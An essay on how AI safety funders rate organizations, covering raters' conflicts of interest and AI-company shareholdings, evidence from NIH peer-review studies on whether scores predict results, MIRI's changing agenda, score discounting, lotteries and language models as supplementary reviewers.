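In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), publicly explained why he was giving to MIRI. A donor choosing between MIRI and FHI could learn almost nothing from his choice, because giving to his own employer would have been improper, however highly he rated it. His gift was still evidence that he preferred MIRI to other groups he was free to support. Similarly, a donor can't treat the lack of money from a recused recommender as a low rating.

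Conflicts of interest sometimes hurt applicants. Scott Alexander's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives complicated conflicts of interest as one reason some great ideas got no funding.

Whether a funder should pay this price depends on how biased the insider is and how little everyone else knows. Suppose a former employee overrates Kestrel by 1 point on average, with a random error of 1 point (standard deviation) on top. A stranger has no bias, but a random error of 2 points. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance:

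$$1^2 + 1^2 = 2 \quad\text{for the former employee,}\qquad 0^2 + 2^2 = 4 \quad\text{for the stranger}$$

The former employee's rating is more accurate than a single stranger's, and would be until the bias reached about 1.7 points. But the average of two independent strangers' ratings is as accurate as the former employee's, and the average of three is more accurate. A funder that can find several competent strangers can therefore require strict recusal without losing accuracy, while a funder that can find only one may do better to hear from the insider and allow for the bias.

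Over many grants, a biased error does more harm than a random one, although this sum counts them as equally harmful. Random errors favour different groups each time, while raters' loyalty favours the same well-connected groups every year, and those groups can use the extra money to hire more people who will later become raters.

The best evidence on the trade-off comes from *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), which studied about 100,000 NIH applications. It counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Some related reviewers were permanent committee members, who tend to have more influence in meetings, and others were temporary. Li compared applicants who had the same number of related reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent.

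Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 2% (a chance of 20% would become 20.4%). But the committee's scores also matched the quality of these applicants' work, measured by later publications and citations, about 30% more closely. Related reviewers' better information had a slightly larger effect than their favourable treatment of applicants, and Li estimated that excluding these reviewers would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by 2% to 3%.

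NIH already excludes an applicant's close colleagues and recent co-authors from reviewing, so Li was measuring milder ties, like the one between two AI safety researchers who pursue the same agenda. A funder could use Li's result to justify letting an interpretability researcher judge interpretability groups, but not to justify letting housemates judge each other. Even reviewers with no formal tie can favour people like themselves, as European reviewers did with applicants from their own country.

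As a compromise, SFF lets people with a tie to an organization answer questions about it but not fund it, so their colleagues still learn some of what insiders know. This works best for facts that others can verify, such as whether Kestrel's main engineer has resigned, and less well for opinions about people, because an insider can mislead colleagues just by choosing which stories to tell.

### Raters and donors with a stake in AI companies

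Recusal is only possible if someone without a conflict is left to decide, and a growing share of AI safety money may come from people who own part of an AI company. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth still depends heavily on AI. SFF can ask its recommenders to withdraw, but Tallinn makes the final decision, and a rule for recommenders doesn't cover his holdings.

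Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, values the company at roughly $1 trillion. At that value, the 5% is worth $50 billion, about fifty times what Coefficient Giving is on track to commit to AI safety this year. Much of the $50 billion may go to causes other than AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of AI safety funding at $40 billion a year and expects it to depend on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings.

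A promise to give the money away changes the conflict of interest without removing it. Suppose a rater owns $1 million of Anthropic shares and is judging a campaign that has a 1% chance of bringing in rules that would halve the company's value. The campaign lowers the expected value of the shares by $5,000. If the rater has pledged 80% of the shares to charity, $4,000 of that loss falls on the charities. A rater who expects those charities to make AI safer could sincerely believe that a high share price is good for the world, and rate the campaign lower for that reason.

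Jobs create a similar tie. Joe Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the beliefs about AI behind its choice of causes, then left to help design the character of Anthropic's models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Such moves can spread useful knowledge in both directions, but they also mean that a rater may be judging the critics of a future employer. For this reason, the draft rules on LTFF managers' own organizations covered jobs they reasonably expected to take.

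Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that these ties undermine the groups that test AI models. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". He objects that many of the groups share board members and have grown with funding from effective altruism. One of his examples is Guidelight, which sets safety standards for AI companies. Its chief executive, Page Hedley, previously advised OpenAI and directed Longview Philanthropy's AI programme.

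Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but not that they have softened anyone's judgement. Guidelight itself fits his argument poorly. Its other co-founder, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". A skeptic could answer that it is easy to speak harshly about a former employer's competitor. Such criticism would be more impressive from someone who owned Anthropic shares or needed a grant from its founders.

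Existing rules only partly cover raters' financial stakes in AI companies. Open Philanthropy's policy bans staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information, but a trading ban leaves people holding whatever they already own. A funder could require raters to declare shares in AI companies, then compare how shareholders and other raters score the same organizations. If shareholders were harsher only towards groups that want to slow AI development, their investments might be the reason. But the people who fear AI most may have refused to buy shares, so the funder would also need to know what raters believed before they had money at stake.

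## Whether ratings predict results, and how far they should move a donor

Raters who agree, judge independently and have no stake in the outcome can still be wrong about which organizations will do the most good. To check whether they were right, a funder has to compare their scores with later results. Researchers call the match between the two predictive validity, and have tested it most thoroughly at NIH, which keeps reviewers' scores and a record of the papers each grant supported.

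### Two readings of the same NIH grants

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score ranking it against the other applications its committee had reviewed, with lower scores being better. They counted the papers from each grant over five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They left out rejected applications because a grant helps a scientist publish, so comparing funded applicants with rejected ones would have mixed the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money.

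Good scores might predict success only because they reflect applicants' past records. To test this, Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's past papers, citations, grants, degrees and institution. Among otherwise similar applicants, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The difference was largest for rare successes, with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren called it good news that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

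Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, limited the same data to the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in results. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have had the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants with scores of 2 or better earned noticeably more citations than the rest, but scores from 3 to 20 were little use for predicting citations. Even among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

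The two results are mostly the same fact in different units, though they sound contradictory. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43. Individual grants varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of 574, so a score that shifts the expected result by 43 citations explains less than 1% of the variation. An extra 15% is well worth having for an agency that makes thousands of grants, but a donor choosing between two well-rated applicants would hardly notice the difference between following the scores and choosing at random.

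Both findings would also make sense if reviewers could screen out weak proposals but couldn't rank strong ones. Fang and colleagues lean towards this view, and it fits the evidence that reviewers agree more about poor proposals than good ones. Li and Agha's data support it less. In their sample, the link between scores and citations was steepest among the very best scores, and grants with better scores didn't produce fewer little-cited papers. But neither analysis included the applications that NIH rejected, where successful screening would mostly show up. Reviewers may be good at screening, good at spotting a few outstanding proposals, and poor at ranking everything in between.

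Some of the remaining link between scores and results may have causes other than reviewers' foresight. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha deal with this by comparing grants within the same year. Their comparison deals less well with another problem: NIH often cut the budgets of grants it funded despite a poor score, which could have reduced their output.

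### Why the same test is harder in AI safety

Citations are a rough measure of scientific influence and a much worse one of risk reduction. Researchers may cite a paper on controlling language models hundreds of times because it helps them build more capable ones. A policy group that persuades a regulator to require safety tests may publish nothing that anyone cites. A funder could instead ask new experts, years later, which grants had succeeded, but those experts would know which groups had become famous and might share the original raters' beliefs about what makes AI dangerous.

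Rejected work is also hard to track. When NIH turns down a professor, the professor still has a job and may do the research anyway. A three-person AI safety group that fails to raise money usually breaks up, and nobody learns what it would have achieved. If the groups a funder supported later look better than the ones it rejected, that may be because of the money they received.

Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small requires about 1,000 grants with comparable scores and outcomes. The LTFF made a little over 820 grants in total, and the SFF's 2025 round listed 88 projects. AI safety ratings might predict results better than NIH scores do, in which case a smaller sample would be enough. But a donor could learn very little from a study of fifty grants that found no relationship.

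### What became of MIRI

MIRI is the obvious test case because Open Philanthropy published its reviewers' opinions of MIRI in 2016, and MIRI has since written candidly about its setbacks.

In 2017, the same year Open Philanthropy increased its support because of one very positive review, MIRI moved much of its effort to new projects. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, and software for testing the researchers' intuitions. He thought anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this work either. MIRI also began keeping most of its results private, partly because they might help others build more capable AI, so outside reviewers could read little of the work its leaders cared about most. Soares accepted that donors would find it harder to know "whether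 our work is worth supporting".

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that Soares thought the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Open Philanthropy made its $7.7 million grant the same year.

By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), wrote that MIRI had turned to policy and public communication in 2023 because it had lost hope in a timely technical solution and was surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger. In 2024 it parted ways with its Agent Foundations team. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone speaking for MIRI said its leaders no longer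 had enough hope in that agenda to keep supporting it, though the commenter personally thought the work did more good than harm. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book arguing that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and was doing only a small amount of technical alignment research. In autumn 2026, it was writing policy memos and running a channel for AI news and analysis.

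A sceptic of the agenda could fairly claim some credit, because MIRI later came to share something close to the advisers' worry about timing. The advisers had warned that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036. In a 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years, and its leaders had abandoned the 2017 projects partly because progress was too slow for such a deadline.

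That still doesn't settle whether the reviewers were right. The work MIRI called a failure in 2020 was private, and the reviewers had never seen it. Agent Foundations research continued alongside that work for several years, and MIRI gave up this research because its leaders lost hope, not because anyone showed that the ideas were wrong. The leaders also didn't conclude that the advisers had backed better ideas. In 2020 MIRI was still "quite pessimistic" about most other alignment proposals, so donors can't learn much from its decision to give up its own approach.

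The failure of a risky project is also weak evidence that its supporters were wrong. Suppose sceptics had given the research a 10% chance of success and supporters a 50% chance, and a donor thought each group equally likely to be right. If the research fails, the donor's confidence that the sceptics were right should rise only from 50% to 64%, because both groups thought failure quite possible.

The reviewers helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI in 2016 by judging papers about mathematical reasoning, but MIRI is now best known for a book. People who think governments must halt the race to superintelligence may consider its recent work its most valuable, while people who think the book is wrong may consider that work harmful. Nobody asked the reviewers to predict any of this. Ratings of an agenda go out of date quickly when an organization is free to change it, so a donor giving unrestricted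 money should also ask how well the organization's people choose what to do next.

### How much to discount a score

Donors can't wait for a proper test of validity, but they can at least allow for noise. High scores tend to be partly luck, because an organization is more likely to come top if its raters happened to be generous. The standard correction pulls each score towards the average:

$$\text{expected true value} = \text{average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{score} - \text{average})$$

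Suppose organizations average 5 out of 10 and one scores 8. If the score has a reliability of 0.2, the best estimate of the average score that a very large number of similar raters would give the organization is 5 + 0.2 × 3, or 5.6. At a reliability of 0.5, the estimate is 6.5. Even an average from that many raters would not necessarily reflect how much the organization reduces risk.

Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2016), in *Funding decision-making systems*, applied the correction to 8,496 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, where the average score was 81 out of 100. With between two and three reviewers per proposal, the scores had a reliability of 0.495. A proposal that scored 90 therefore had an expected true score of 85.5, with a 95% range of about 73 to 98, so its true score could easily have been below average.

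Discounting scores toward the average doesn't change the order of organizations if every score is equally reliable and the same average applies to all of them. It can change the order when some organizations have been reviewed more carefully than others. Suppose the average is 5, and one group has an 8 from a single rater with a reliability of 0.2. Another group has a mean score of 7 from six such raters, which has a reliability of 0.6 if their errors are independent. After discounting, the first group scores 5.6 and the second 6.2, so the donor should prefer the second, even though its original score was lower.

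The choice of average matters too, because an 8 in a group of applicants who average 5 means something different from an 8 among finalists who average 7. At a reliability of 0.2, the finalist's adjusted score is 7.2. Reliability will usually be lower among finalists, since they differ less, so a donor shouldn't apply the figure from a full pool of applicants to them.

The correction assumes that raters' errors are random, average out to zero and don't depend on how good the organization is. It also works best when true values and errors both follow a bell curve. Two of these assumptions look doubtful in AI safety.

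One assumption is that errors average out. Suppose every rater gives a famous organization two extra points for its name, so it scores 8 when its work alone would have earned 6. A donor who knew this would subtract the two points before discounting, and at a reliability of 0.5 would arrive at 5.5 instead of 6.5. But the donor couldn't detect the bias from the scores alone. The shared bias also makes raters agree more, so their ratings look more reliable and the donor discounts them less. With enough raters to reach a reliability of 0.9, the donor would put the organization at 7.7 instead of 5.9. Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that the correction removes random errors but not systematic ones.

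The other doubtful assumption is the bell curve. Many funders believe that a few organizations achieve most of the good. If they are right, a high score can raise an organization's expected value much more than the formula implies. Suppose that one organization in fifty is a great success worth 100 units of good and the others are worth 1 each, so the average is about 3. Suppose also that raters give their top score to 40% of the future successes and to 5% of the rest. An organization with a top score then has only a 14% chance of being a great success, but its expected value is about 15, five times the average. An organization without a top score still has an expected value of about 2.3.

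A donor who believes these figures should give to organizations with top scores but expect six out of seven not to become great successes. The donor also shouldn't rule out an organization for lacking a top score, since 60% of great successes never got one. The calculation changes completely if the extremes come from the raters' errors instead. If a few raters greatly overrate ordinary projects, most of the very highest scores are mistakes, and a donor should discount them more than moderately high ones. Nobody has the data to tell which pattern is more common in AI safety.

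### How often funders choose the wrong proposals

Noise also affects how often a funder backs the wrong groups. Bartoš and Martinková showed that, if true quality and errors follow bell curves, the expected share of wrong choices depends only on the reliability of the averaged scores and the proportion of applicants that win funding.

In their NIH example, one reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 and applications had 2.79 reviewers on average, so the averaged scores had a reliability of 0.59. The correlation between an application's averaged score and its true quality is the square root of that, or 0.77. NIH funded the best 18% by score. At that correlation, about 10.9% of applications would be in the top 18% on both score and true quality. So out of 1,000 applications, NIH would fund about 109 of the 180 best and miss the other 71, funding 71 weaker ones instead.

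Choosing a smaller share of applicants makes errors more common. Across the funders that Bartoš and Martinková examined, the estimated share of wrong choices ranged from 18%, where about half of the proposals were funded, to 75%, where only 5% were. Most of the variation came from the share of proposals each funder accepted. An AI safety funder that picks the best tenth of its applicants, using three raters who each have a reliability of 0.2, should expect about 57% of its choices to fall outside the true top tenth, compared with 90% if it chose at random.

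These figures are minimums because the raters' consensus may itself be a poor guide to an organization's effect on risk. Most wrong choices lose little value because the chosen organization is almost as good as the best one. But if a few organizations hold most of the value, missing one of them loses far more than the number of errors suggests.

### More raters

Hiring more raters is the simplest response. The table extends the NIH example, again assuming that raters' errors are independent.

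| Raters per application | Reliability of the average | Winners outside the true top 18% |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 0.59 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 30% |
| 12 | 0.86 | 22% |
| 24 | 0.93 | 16% |

Going from three raters to six removes a quarter of the errors, but doubling again to twelve would remove slightly fewer. Adding raters who share sources and friends would help less. A funder could save effort by asking for extra opinions only where they could change the decision. Mutz and colleagues make a similar recommendation to the Austrian fund, suggesting that its board could discuss only proposals between roughly the 55th and 75th percentiles.

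They also tested graded funding, in which a better score earns a larger share of the requested money. In a simulation with the same total budget, all-or-nothing grants went to 32% of proposals and graded grants to 58%. A proposal with a perfect score from two reviewers had about an 80% chance of getting some money under graded funding, compared with 60% under all-or-nothing funding. But a proposal that scored only 70 also had a better chance, about 30% instead of 18%. Spreading money makes a funder less likely to miss good groups, but it also means backing more weak ones. It suits research that can be scaled down to fit a smaller budget. A new organization that needs four people may not be able to do anything with enough money for one, which is a reason to prefer the curves that recommenders draw in the S-process.

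### Lotteries among good proposals

Fang and colleagues suggest that if reviewers can't rank the better proposals, they could instead identify the top 20% and let NIH choose among those at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

A lottery among applicants who pass the bar has advantages in a small field. A famous name or a friend on the panel can't help an applicant in the draw, and a rejected group can honestly tell other donors that it was unlucky. In recent Australian simulations, many winning applications lost when different reviewers judged them, which suggests that funders' decisions already depend partly on chance, though funders don't admit it.

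The data are less favourable to a lottery than Fang and colleagues imply. They found that each percentile point of improvement in score was associated with 9.6 more citations. If NIH could fund half of the applications in its top 20%, choosing those with the best scores would produce winners that scored about five points better, on average, than winners chosen by lottery. That difference corresponds to about 48 citations per grant, roughly a sixth of the average in Li and Agha's data. Some of it probably comes from the rise in citations over time, but if NIH had already paid for the reviews, a lottery would waste useful information. A lottery makes more sense if it greatly reduces reviewers' work, for instance because they only have to judge whether a proposal is good enough.

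AI safety funders who believe in rare, enormous successes could lose more from a strict lottery, because it would give exceptional proposals no better odds than the rest. NIH reviewers did seem able to recognize a few such proposals. A funder could fund the best-rated proposals directly and draw lots only among those near the cut-off.

Choosing between similar groups by lottery would also let a funder measure what its grants achieve, if it followed both the winners and the losers. Because chance would decide who got the money, later differences between them would have to come from the grant or from luck, not from the raters' taste. The funder would still need scores from before the draw to learn whether raters can predict success. With twenty or thirty groups a year, it could detect only large effects unless several funders pooled their results.

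### Language models as extra reviewers

A language model can rate applications in minutes for almost no money, and fatigue doesn't affect its ratings. A funder can also hide names from it, or ask it the same question twice to measure how much its answers vary. Both are hard to arrange with busy experts.

In the *APRES* tests, many pairs of models agreed more often than human committees did, but models could easily agree for bad reasons. They learn from much of the same text, including years of praise for well-known AI safety groups, and may recognize a group from its style even when its name is removed. A funder that counted ten such models as ten independent raters would give their scores far too much weight.

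An applicant who suspects that a funder uses a particular model can also revise an application until the model rates it highly, which nobody can do with a human panel. And a funder might ask the best models to rate campaigns that target the companies selling those models.

A funder could test whether models predict results by having both models and human raters score recent applications, and sealing the scores before the groups produce any results. It could later compare the scores with what the groups went on to do. Using old applications would be less fair because the models' training data may include the outcomes, which would make the models seem better at predicting than they are.

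Until somebody tests whether AI models' ratings predict results, models look more useful for finding faults than for giving scores. A human needs only a few minutes to check a model's claim that Kestrel Lab's budget doesn't add up or that another team published the same proof two years ago, so it doesn't matter how reliable the model's judgments are in general.
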